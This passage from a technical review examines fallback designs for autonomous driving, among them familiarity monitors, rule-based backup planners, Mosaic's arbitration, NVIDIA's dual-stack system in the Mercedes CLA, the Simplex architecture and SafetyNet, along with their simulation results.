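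Other closed-loop tests give little reason to expect that combining planners helps by itself. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists results on a standard nuPlan test for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and for a hybrid that adds a learned component to it. The hybrid scored 92.77 out of 100, and PDM-Closed alone scored 92.84.

Some recent systems keep a hard switch but use other triggers. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between PDM-Closed and a learned planner according to their scores and the type of scenario. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a planner that uses a learned policy only when all 15 rule-based proposals would crash, leave the road or make no progress. The system then simulates the policy's top-ranked actions for one second, scores them and picks one. This trigger needs no measure of familiarity, but it may give the learned policy control in the unusual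 situations it was trained on least.

### Strange scenes that look familiar

RuleFuser protects the car in an unfamiliar scene only if the pseudo-counts fall there. For the planner trained in Boston, the average total pseudo-count fell from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore. For the one trained in Singapore, it fell only from 1.07 million in Singapore to 0.85 million in Boston. If the learned and rule-based planners had equal weight in the training city, the first drop would reduce the learned planner's weight from 50% to 25%, but the second would reduce it only to 44%.

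Some of this difference is justified. In Singapore, the learned planner trained in Boston had a path error 0.32 metres larger than the locally trained one. In Boston, the planner trained in Singapore had an error 0.16 metres larger than the local one. The pseudo-counts therefore fell further where the learned planner lost more accuracy, though two cities are too few to establish a pattern.

Density models can also give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports this for models trained on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks and tested on pictures of house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that this happens because the flows they studied learn to predict each pixel from its neighbours, which works on almost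 any smooth image. Such a model could therefore rate a camera view full of fog as very familiar.

An input can also have high density without being typical, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A standard bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions is densest at its centre, but more than 99% of samples lie 8 to 12 units away from it. A point at the centre would get the highest possible pseudo-count, although the data contain nothing like it. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low.

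RuleFuser is less exposed to the pixel problem because its flow works on the encoder's output. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect unfamiliar images better when they work on features from an image classifier. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar example gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for random guessing. With these features, flows trained on faces or house numbers scored close to 100%, but a flow trained on object photographs scored only 73% at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that density in a latent space can match leading detectors.

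However, pseudo-counts, like visit counts, don't reflect anything missing from the observation, such as an ambulance's siren. The encoder can also discard differences between scenes that the observation does include, because it is trained to keep information useful for choosing between trajectories in the training city.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They proved that the training objective behind Posterior Network pulls the total count for familiar inputs towards a fixed target, regardless of how much data there is. The target is roughly the inverse of a weight that the developer chooses. Charpentier and colleagues set this weight to 0.00001, so the target is about 100,000 counts whether there are ten thousand training examples or ten million. In experiments on images, the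 measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the amount of data grew.

RuleFuser's training objective differs slightly, so the proof does not cover it exactly, but the criticism probably applies. Shen and colleagues conclude that such methods can still detect unfamiliar inputs. RuleFuser mainly needs a detector, but developers should not treat N_prior as a number of real examples that would justify overruling the rules.

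### Robust imitative planning

An older method responds to unfamiliar scenes without any baseline. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to estimate how likely a human expert would be to drive a given path. Their robust imitative planning (RIP) picks the path whose lowest rating is highest:

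chosen path = the y that maximises min_k log q_k(y | x)

Here x is the observation and q_k(y | x) is the likelihood that network k assigns to path y. The Tsinghua group's conservative planner later applied the same worst-case principle to predictions of other vehicles' motion.

Filos and colleagues trained RIP in one simulated CARLA town and tested it on road shapes that town did not have. The table shows the share of successful attempts, and each result is based on 40 to 70 attempts.

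| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the networks | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic network (RIP) | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Averaging worked about as well as pessimism. At roundabouts, the two differed by two successes in 50 attempts, so most of the gain came from using several networks. These were strong results in 2020, but even the best version failed at more than half of the roundabouts. RIP can reject a path that one network rates as implausible, but it cannot find a good one if none of the networks has learned to drive there. It also keeps driving if all the networks predict that a human would, so it lacks the caution of a braking rule.

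RIP adjusts its path continuously instead of choosing from a list. It did noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes when limited to a fixed library of trajectories. RuleFuser generates new candidates for each situation, which should reduce this problem, but it still cannot choose a manoeuvre that is missing from its set.

Filos and colleagues recognised that pessimism was not always enough, and proposed that the car ask a human to take over or switch to a safe policy when the networks' ratings vary too much. They tested only the request for help, with the simulator's autopilot as the expert, and the success rate rose as the networks learned from its demonstrations. In 50 crashes, the variation between networks four seconds before impact was a useful warning, while the likelihood that the single-network planner assigned to its own path was not.

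### Familiar scenes that go wrong

Later researchers have applied density models to the internal features of driving networks. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features of a traffic-prediction network and estimates the prediction error separately. *DRARL* (2025) generates plausible next states from the last few moments and flags the real state if it is improbable among them.

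Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a broader test in *REDOUBT* (2025), with four learned planners on nuPlan. They treated the more common half of the scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Their density model, combined with the planner's confidence in its trajectories, reached an average AUROC of 82% to 85%, compared with 74% to 76% for a Gaussian mixture model.

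An AUROC of 82% is still low for a trigger. In simulation with reactive traffic, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenes also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones. If 1,000 scenes had the same mix as the dataset, with 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar, the trigger would flag about 48 of the familiar scenes and 19 of the unfamiliar ones. It would miss most of the unfamiliar scenes, and most of its alarms would be false.

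Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to whether the planner will fail. Wang and colleagues show a planner colliding during a left turn in dense traffic, even though its training had included this type of scene. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured this for VAD, a learned, camera-based planner. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than two metres from the human path on average or caused a collision that the human path avoided. Density models of VAD's internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50% to 53%, little better than chance.

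A small network trained on examples of failure reached 90% using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve it. But the task is made easier because the failure label depends largely on the planned path, which is one of the inputs. The same inputs gave only 70% when the task was to predict whether the plan would pass within one metre of another road user.

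These results suggest that RuleFuser's pseudo-counts would miss many failures in familiar traffic, where the learned planner has the most weight. Density might still be useful after a move to another city, which the results don't test because the training and test scenes came from the same dataset. A monitor trained on past failures might become unreliable in a new city.

Even with the better monitor, a fallback would have to take over often and would still miss many failures. Without the monitor, 31% of VAD's plans failed by the researchers' definition. If a fallback had replaced the fifth of plans that the monitor rated riskiest, 17% of the remaining plans would still have failed.

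## Whether rule-based planners do better where learned ones fail

Handing control to a baseline helps only if the baseline drives better than the learned policy in the situations that trigger the switch. A reliable trigger does not ensure this, because situations that are hard for a neural network can also be hard for a set of rules. Several studies from 2026 tested both kinds of planner in the same simulated situations. The results depended on the baseline and the type of situation, and in many cases both planners crashed.

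### Sixteen textbook planners

UniAD is a neural network from 2023 that detects vehicles in camera images, predicts where they will go and passes this information to a learned planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced only this planner, testing sixteen rule-based planners in its place. Each combined one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing how to move along it. They all used UniAD's own detections, forecasts and estimate of the drivable area, without a detailed map, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

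The most demanding tests used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and inserts extra cars. It scores planners from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by an average rating for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Of the sixteen textbook planners, nine scored higher and seven lower. The best reached 41.8, but the average of all sixteen was 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's score.

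The best planner's lead is unlikely to be due to luck. Its gain of 9.7 points is about seven times the standard error, and Look had tuned the planners on a different dataset. The standard error is probably somewhat too small, because many of the scenarios are variants of the same scenes.

The winning planner uses textbook methods in two stages. First, a search method called hybrid A* tries short arcs that a car can drive, looking for a path on which the whole car clears every stationary obstacle. An optimiser then chooses steering and acceleration for the next three seconds. It starts from several guesses, including the path, copies of it shifted to either side, and braking. It compares the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast positions of other vehicles, and keeps the best plan that avoids a collision. In one scenario, a car stood still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner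 drove on and hit it after four seconds, while the winning planner passed it on the left.

| Inserted car | Gain from the best textbook planner | Standard error of the gain | Its score | Score of UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 | 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 | 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
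| None | 8.1 | 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the test car | −1.0 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

Caution explains only part of the textbook planner's advantage over UniAD's planner. The textbook planner accelerated more slowly from the start, but its advantage was smallest, at 4.0 points, in the scenarios where it was much slower than UniAD's. Where the two drove at similar speeds, the advantage was 14.6 points.

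The textbook planner's advantage disappeared when another car steered at the test car. The planner relies on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the swerve. In its largest losses, the textbook planner drove more slowly than UniAD's own planner, so the test car was still in the way when the other car arrived. With UniAD's planner, the test car had already passed.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route 31 times, also hit a car 131 times, and avoided the cars but did not finish 20 times. Even with a perfect trigger, switching to the textbook planner would have turned only about one in six of these crashes into a completed route. The real figure could be lower, because the textbook planner drove each run from the start, while a fallback has to take over from wherever the learned planner has put the car, perhaps a second before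 impact.

Learned planners have also improved since UniAD. A 2026 model called WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, more than the best textbook planner. HUGSIM inserts only cars and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours a planner that swerves around obstacles.

### Collisions with detected vehicles

A second planner that shares the learned model's perception can prevent a crash only if that perception has detected the danger. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined collisions by two learned models in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator of near-collisions. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

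A vehicle counted as detected if the model found it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 metres away. Raising this threshold from 30% to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's figure only from 98% to 89%. However, DiffusionDrive also detected the other vehicle in 93% of all test runs, including those without a crash. The 96% figure therefore shows that missed vehicles cause few of these collisions, but not that the model had enough information to avoid the rest. A planner also needs the other vehicle's speed and a good forecast of its path.

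A second experiment gives better evidence on this point. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes for each model, worked out a safe escape for each, and retrained only the planning part of the network. The collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. The perception part had not changed, so it already supplied enough information to avoid about half of the collisions.

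This supports the case for a second planner, but the improved planner was still a learned one, so more training may work as well as a fallback when developers can identify and simulate the missing situations. Each generated scene contained only one threatening vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so the scenes cover a small part of what a car might meet.

### A rule-based planner in the learned model's place

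ROSE-Drive, the system in which specialised routines take over parts of the control, provides evidence against a general rule-based fallback. Huang and colleagues replaced its learned model, AutoMoT, with a planner that searches over short arcs, guided by the perceived drivable area and the route. They kept the perception system, the specialised routines and the safety checks. The table shows each version's successful routes in a single run of a benchmark in the CARLA simulator.

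| Version | 44 varied routes | 18 difficult routes | Total of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Learned model alone | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Rule-based planner instead of the learned model | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Routines take over the whole vehicle | 32 | 9 | 41 |

The rule-based version did worse than the learned model alone, even though it had the specialised routines. This test is harder than a fallback's job, because the planner also had to handle all the ordinary driving. The 18 difficult routes are more relevant, since the researchers chose them partly because the learned model did badly on them. On those routes the rule-based planner nearly caught up, with six successes against seven.

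The same system's rules for merging, crossing traffic and passing obstacles also use explicit calculations, and they account for most of the rise from 39 to 60 successes. ROSE-Drive therefore suggests that rules written for a particular manoeuvre can make a good fallback where a general rule-based driver does not.

Normally, a routine can set the speed while the learned model continues to steer. The last row of the table shows the result when each active routine had to control the whole vehicle, with the rule-based planner supplying any missing path or speed. The system succeeded on 19 fewer routes. During one merge, the learned model steered usefully but commanded full braking, and the routine accelerated instead. Giving a baseline control of the whole vehicle would have discarded the useful steering too.

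The full system's result was near-perfect partly because its developers had revised the routines using 82 of the benchmark's 220 routes, including ones that the learned model found hard. On the other 138 routes, the success rate was 93.5% with or without the routines. But on 160 held-out routes from a newer version of the benchmark, the routines raised the success rate from 73% to 95%.

### Ordinary and unusual traffic

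Le Large and colleagues compare planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios from nuPlan, and interPlan, a set of 80 unusual ones, such as those with crashed cars on the road. The surrounding traffic reacts to the planner's car, and scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
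| PDM-Open | learned | 54.2 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with rules to select the path | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Diffusion Planner scores 5 points higher than the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula, in ordinary traffic and 6.5 points lower in unusual traffic, a pattern that justifies a fallback. But FlowDrive beats the Intelligent Driver Model in both, so the formula would be a poor fallback for it. PDM-Closed, a stronger rule-based planner, beats all three purely learned planners in both kinds of traffic. Its score still drops 51 points from ordinary to unusual traffic, slightly more than FlowDrive's, so using rules doesn't guarantee steady performance.

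Which planner does better also depends on the type of unusual situation. In medium and dense traffic, PDM-Closed scored about 61 and FlowDrive* about 40. FlowDrive* led by 78 to 54 when a pedestrian stepped into the road, and by 27 to 9 when the car had to overtake a parked vehicle. PDM-Closed considers only paths within one metre of the lane's centre, which probably explains its weakness at overtaking. Hybrid A* can search for a way around obstacles, and it gained most in scenarios with standing cars. Each type has only ten scenarios, so small differences mean little. Still, a trigger that measures only how unfamiliar a scene is would not be enough to choose between the planners.

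### Mosaic's arbitration

Mosaic needs no measure of familiarity because it compares the two planners' proposals directly. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each propose a trajectory.
2. A verifier simulates the next two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity, and rejects any trajectory on which the car would cause a collision.
3. A cost function scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the better one. If the scores are equal, it follows FlowDrive*.
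4. If the verifier has rejected both, the car brakes in a straight line. This emergency stop does not have to pass the verifier.

The score in the third step is

score = C · D · W · G · (7·T + 5·P + 2·K) / 14

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. C is lower the more severe any predicted collision is, D is the share of positions on the drivable area, and W is lower if the car drives against the traffic. T, P and K are scores for time to collision, progress and comfort, respectively. G penalises trajectories that cover less than a fifth of the distance expected at the current speed.

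Suppose a moving car can stop behind a van or pass it. Stopping is safe and comfortable, so T and K are 1, but it covers only a tenth of the expected distance, so P is 0.1 and G is 0.5. With C, D and W at 1, stopping scores 0.5 × 9.5/14 = 0.34. Passing has a T of 0.6 and makes full, comfortable progress, but a tenth of its positions lie off the drivable area, so it scores 0.9 × 11.2/14 = 0.72, and the car passes. Among trajectories the verifier accepts, the cost function strongly favours progress, and it gives no more weight to caution when a scene is unfamiliar.

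On Val14, PDM-Closed's proposal scored higher in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 18.6%. The other 52.6% were ties, which went to FlowDrive*, so it drove about 71% of the time. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's proposal in 0.45% of steps, FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%, and both in 0.12% (197 of 166,806 steps).

When the verifier rejected FlowDrive*, PDM-Closed had an acceptable trajectory about two thirds of the time. If the rejections had been independent, the verifier would have rejected both planners in only about three steps instead of 197. Situations that are difficult for one planner are usually difficult for the other, and the shared verifier can also reject both because of the same bad forecast.

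| Version on Val14 | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier and brake | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's verifier and brake | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The verifier and the brake accounted for the fall in collisions. Adding a second planner reduced the number of scenarios in which the car failed completely, but did not reduce collisions further. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 10 points more than FlowDrive* alone and about 11 to 13 more than PDM-Closed. Mosaic sometimes switches to the worse planner, so it scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner in four of Val14's fourteen scenario types.

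Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Some scenarios began with a crash already under way, and others had false detections in the recorded data. The benchmark gives the planners the recorded objects and a detailed map, so it does not show how Mosaic would perform with a car's own perception errors.

### A harder emergency stop

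In an emergency, the original versions of both planners braked at 4.05 m/s², and only at speeds below 5 m/s. Mosaic checks for collisions at every speed and brakes at 8.0 m/s². Le Large and colleagues raised the braking rate because 4.05 m/s² is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking, which is too gentle for a last resort.

The two-second check makes the stronger brake necessary. At speed v, the verifier first detects a collision with a stationary obstacle when the obstacle is 2v away. A car braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can stop in time only if v is at most 4a. With the gentler brake, that limit is 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h. With the stronger one, it is 32 m/s, or 115 km/h. Any delay before braking lowers both limits.

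The researchers tested the new verifier and the stronger brake together, so the effect of each is unknown. They also counted only collisions that were the car's fault. Being hit from behind after an emergency stop would probably not count, although harder braking makes it more likely.

### Recovery manoeuvres instead of braking

A car that brakes for a permanent obstacle still has to get past it, a process Liu and colleagues call recovery planning. AutoAgent0's extra manoeuvres are meant to do this, and they raised both its success rate and its collisions.

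The fallback starts when the verifier has rejected all of the learned planner's trajectories. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, receives the front-camera view and the reasons for the rejection. It chooses from fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing, changing lanes or making a three-point turn. Ordinary software then generates versions of the manoeuvre with different distances and speeds, and the verifier checks them. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to three times in total. If no version passes after the third choice, the car brakes.

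The choice of manoeuvre matters more than having many available. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, its success rate was one percentage point lower than with braking alone, and it had about four times as many collisions. The success rate rose only when the language model chose the manoeuvre, and feedback from the verifier raised the rate further.

The researchers also varied how strict the verifier was. The verifier gives a trajectory a score of zero if it predicts a collision within a few seconds, and otherwise scores the trajectory on time to collision, progress and lane keeping. The table covers 34 routes, and a timeout means the car did not finish within three minutes.

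| Minimum score | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

Moving from 0.43 to the strictest setting removed the last two collisions but added ten timeouts. The differences between 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 are probably noise, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but strict settings clearly cause more timeouts.

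The main omission in these tests is the language model's response time. A request typically took 4.2 seconds, and the simulator paused while it ran. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 42 metres while waiting for an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not show that a car would be protected during the delay, and say that a real vehicle would need a separate, faster safety system. They also trained parts of the object detector on sensor data from the same simulator and did not measure how much this contributed to the results.

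### Keeping an escape route open

AESOP, a drone system from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), addresses this delay by combining a fast anomaly detector with a slower language model. When the detector raises an alarm, the language model classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless and, if it is dangerous, selects where the drone should land. Meanwhile, the drone slows down and follows a path from which it can still reach the possible landing areas. If the anomaly proves harmless, the drone continues its flight.

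The waiting path matters because options can disappear during the delay. A drone flying at 5 m/s travels 10 metres in two seconds, and may no longer be able to stop at a roof that was within reach when the alarm began. In simulated flights, an earlier method that ignored the delay lost some options this way, while AESOP landed in the chosen area every time.

FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), does more of the reasoning in advance. During normal operation, it uses models that process images and text to identify possible fallback goals and likely dangers. When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS quickly plans a path to one of these goals that avoids unsafe areas. The researchers demonstrated it on a drone that had to land on a safe roof instead of a burning building, and on a four-legged robot that had to avoid a chemical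 spill.

Such fallbacks suit the situation better than a fixed braking rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats the response to an alarm as something developers should specify before deployment, along with the monitor itself. But a car has fewer safe ways to wait than a drone. Slowing down in a junction or on a motorway can create a new danger, and other vehicles may fill a gap at the roadside before the system has selected a response.

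Liu and colleagues adapted AESOP to driving and tested it on 80 familiar and 80 unfamiliar routes from Fail2Drive. The learned planner alone succeeded on 75.0% of the familiar routes and 52.5% of the unfamiliar ones. With the adapted AESOP, which could choose only between driving normally and heading for a place to stop, these rates fell to 52.5% and 45.0%. When it could also choose from AutoAgent0's manoeuvres, the rates were 62.5% and 60.0%, which was worse than the learned planner alone on familiar routes but better on unfamiliar ones. The adaptation planned only three seconds ahead and ran once on each route, so these results are weak evidence about how well AESOP's original design could work in a car.

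## Production cars with a second, rule-based driving stack

So far, the evidence has come from simulators and test vehicles. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is a production car whose driver assistance system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, has two driving stacks, one learned and one rule-based. Each stack is a complete set of programs that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Both are part of NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software.

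### Two stacks and an evaluator

The first stack is end-to-end, meaning a neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory. The second, which NVIDIA calls classical, divides the work into steps such as detecting objects and planning a path, so engineers can inspect each one. NVIDIA uses the end-to-end stack for core driving and the classical one for redundancy and safety limits.

At the CES trade fair in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that nobody can know the learned stack is perfectly safe without driving it forever (transcript in Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building a second stack whose decisions engineers can trace. Both stacks run at the same time, and a "policy and safety evaluator" determines which one drives.

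Huang called the learned stack Alpamayo, which is also the name of a family of open research models. NVIDIA suggests using the first, a 10-billion-parameter model, as a teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. Test results for the open model therefore do not show how well the CLA drives.

### Four accounts of the trigger

According to Huang, the learned stack drives when the evaluator is very confident that it can do so safely. Otherwise, control returns to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence. It could use disagreement within an ensemble, a score from the network itself or a check of the planned path.

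Other accounts from NVIDIA differ. Sarah Tariq, who heads its driving software, presented a demonstration drive in San Francisco. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which Tariq said is usually the learned stack's. This resembles Mosaic, which scores the proposals of two planners. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, gave a third account to Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post. In his example, the learned stack plans to turn right into a gap at a red light where this is forbidden, and the classical stack blocks the turn.

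The fourth account is a diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025). It has separate labels for "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", and shows the system outputting either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The system may therefore check for both unusual situations and unsafe plans.

The accounts can all be true of one system, but they imply different behaviour. If the car meets an unfamiliar scene and the learned stack plans a legal path clear of obstacles, a trigger based on confidence might hand over to the classical stack, while a veto based on traffic rules would let the car follow the planned path.

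Neither Huang nor NVIDIA's product pages give a threshold, a rule for returning control, or the share of driving time in which the classical stack takes over. Tariq's "usually" could mean 60% of decisions or 99.99%. NVIDIA also has not published a comparison of the car's safety with and without the classical stack.

The CLA has the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme. Kani explains in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the rating covers crash protection and active safety functions such as automatic emergency braking. It does not test how the evaluator chooses between the stacks.

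### Driver assistance now, robotaxis planned

The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance on the standard automation scale, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. NVIDIA often calls it "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the standard has no such level. Mercedes-Benz launched the system in China and North America and plans to offer it to selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026.

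La Rocco found on test rides that the car drove cautiously, waiting longer than necessary and leaving gaps unused. Se noticed brief hesitations and some braking for no visible reason. A passenger cannot tell which stack caused this behaviour. But during one right turn in Berlin, the car moved off so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it, and the classical stack did not prevent this.

A supervising driver can correct both kinds of switching error, by braking when the evaluator accepts a bad plan and by accelerating when the car stops needlessly. A Level 4 car has no human fallback within its defined area and set of conditions, so if the learned stack fails, the classical one has to continue the trip or bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition.

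GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars* reports that NVIDIA plans to use DRIVE AV in a robotaxi fleet, starting in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and reaching 28 cities by 2028. Mercedes-Benz is preparing a version of its S-Class for driverless use. The two companies extended their partnership in October 2026 and named automated luxury-car services as a goal. Nordqvist (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*, notes that they gave no launch date or independent safety results.

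NVIDIA now sells the software as the Alpamayo Stack, which it says combines the learned driver with "independent safety safeguards". That phrase leaves unclear whether the safeguards still include a complete second driver.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding a complex controller with a simple one is much older than DRIVE AV. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) proposed it as a way to make complicated software reliable. The design, called the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch between them.

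*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting a list. A fast sorting program may contain errors, while a slow one has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

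A driving command is harder to check, because nobody can say in advance whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it might not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise, the switch allows the complex controller's command, even if it looks odd.

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a truck standing 32 metres ahead, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². From speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, or 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. The car can recover as long as the gap is at least that long. The complex controller issues a command every half second:

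| Command for the next half second | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 15 m/s | 24.5 m | 22.5 m | accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 16 m/s | 24.25 m | 25.6 m | reject |

The rejected command would have left the car 24 metres from the truck, but the simple controller could no longer have prevented the crash. If the car holds its speed and the complex controller then commands it to do so again, following that second command would shrink the gap to 17 metres. The switch rejects it, and the simple controller stops the car two metres from the truck.

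The protection depends on the car braking as hard as the switch assumes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s. The switch would still not trigger until the car was 24.5 metres from the truck, and the car would hit the truck at about 5 m/s.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

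NVIDIA's system has the same three parts as Simplex but differs in two ways. First, its classical stack is simple only compared with a large neural network. It has to detect objects, predict traffic and plan a path, and NVIDIA describes it as certified and traceable, which is weaker than a proof that it always recovers. Second, the region from which it can recover also depends on what other road users do. A car that pulls into the gap ahead of the CLA can instantly put it outside that region, even if neither stack has made a mistake.

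### SafetyNet

An older driving system with a similar design does come with measurements. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a learned planner that they built at Toyota's self-driving division and trained on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A set of rules checks every trajectory it proposes:

- The acceleration, the steering and the rate at which they change must stay within limits.
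- The car must not leave the drivable surface, run a red light or stop sign, or take another vehicle's right of way.
- The trajectory must not meet the predicted position of another road user or come too close to one.

If the learned trajectory passes the checks, the car follows it. If not, the system generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It chooses the one closest to the learned trajectory from those that pass the same checks. Hoel's highway truck, by contrast, always braked hard when it fell back.

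The researchers tested the system in simulations based on 80 hours of other recordings. The simulated road users could brake for the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With rule checks and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

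Collisions, which included coming within five centimetres of a road edge, fell by 95%, from one every 11 miles to one every 217. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92%, probably because the rules reject trajectories that brake too abruptly. The trade-off was a 29.5% rise in passive driving, in which the car fell behind the human driver's recorded position and was at least 5 m/s slower.

Planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving did much worse on their own, but adding the rules also brought their collision rates close to zero. Vitelli and colleagues see this as a way to test immature planners safely. It also suggests that the rules provided most of the safety. The comparison did not include the rule-based part alone, so it does not show how much the learned planner added.

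In a road test with a safety driver, the system drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco, and the fallback was in control 7.9% of the time. The test was too short to confirm the safety gain, because at the simulated collision rate a car would have about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. SafetyNet's planner collided far more often than a current one should, which left more collisions for a rule check to remove. The open dataset that NVIDIA released with Alpamayo contains 1,727 hours of driving, almost six times as much as SafetyNet's planner was trained on.

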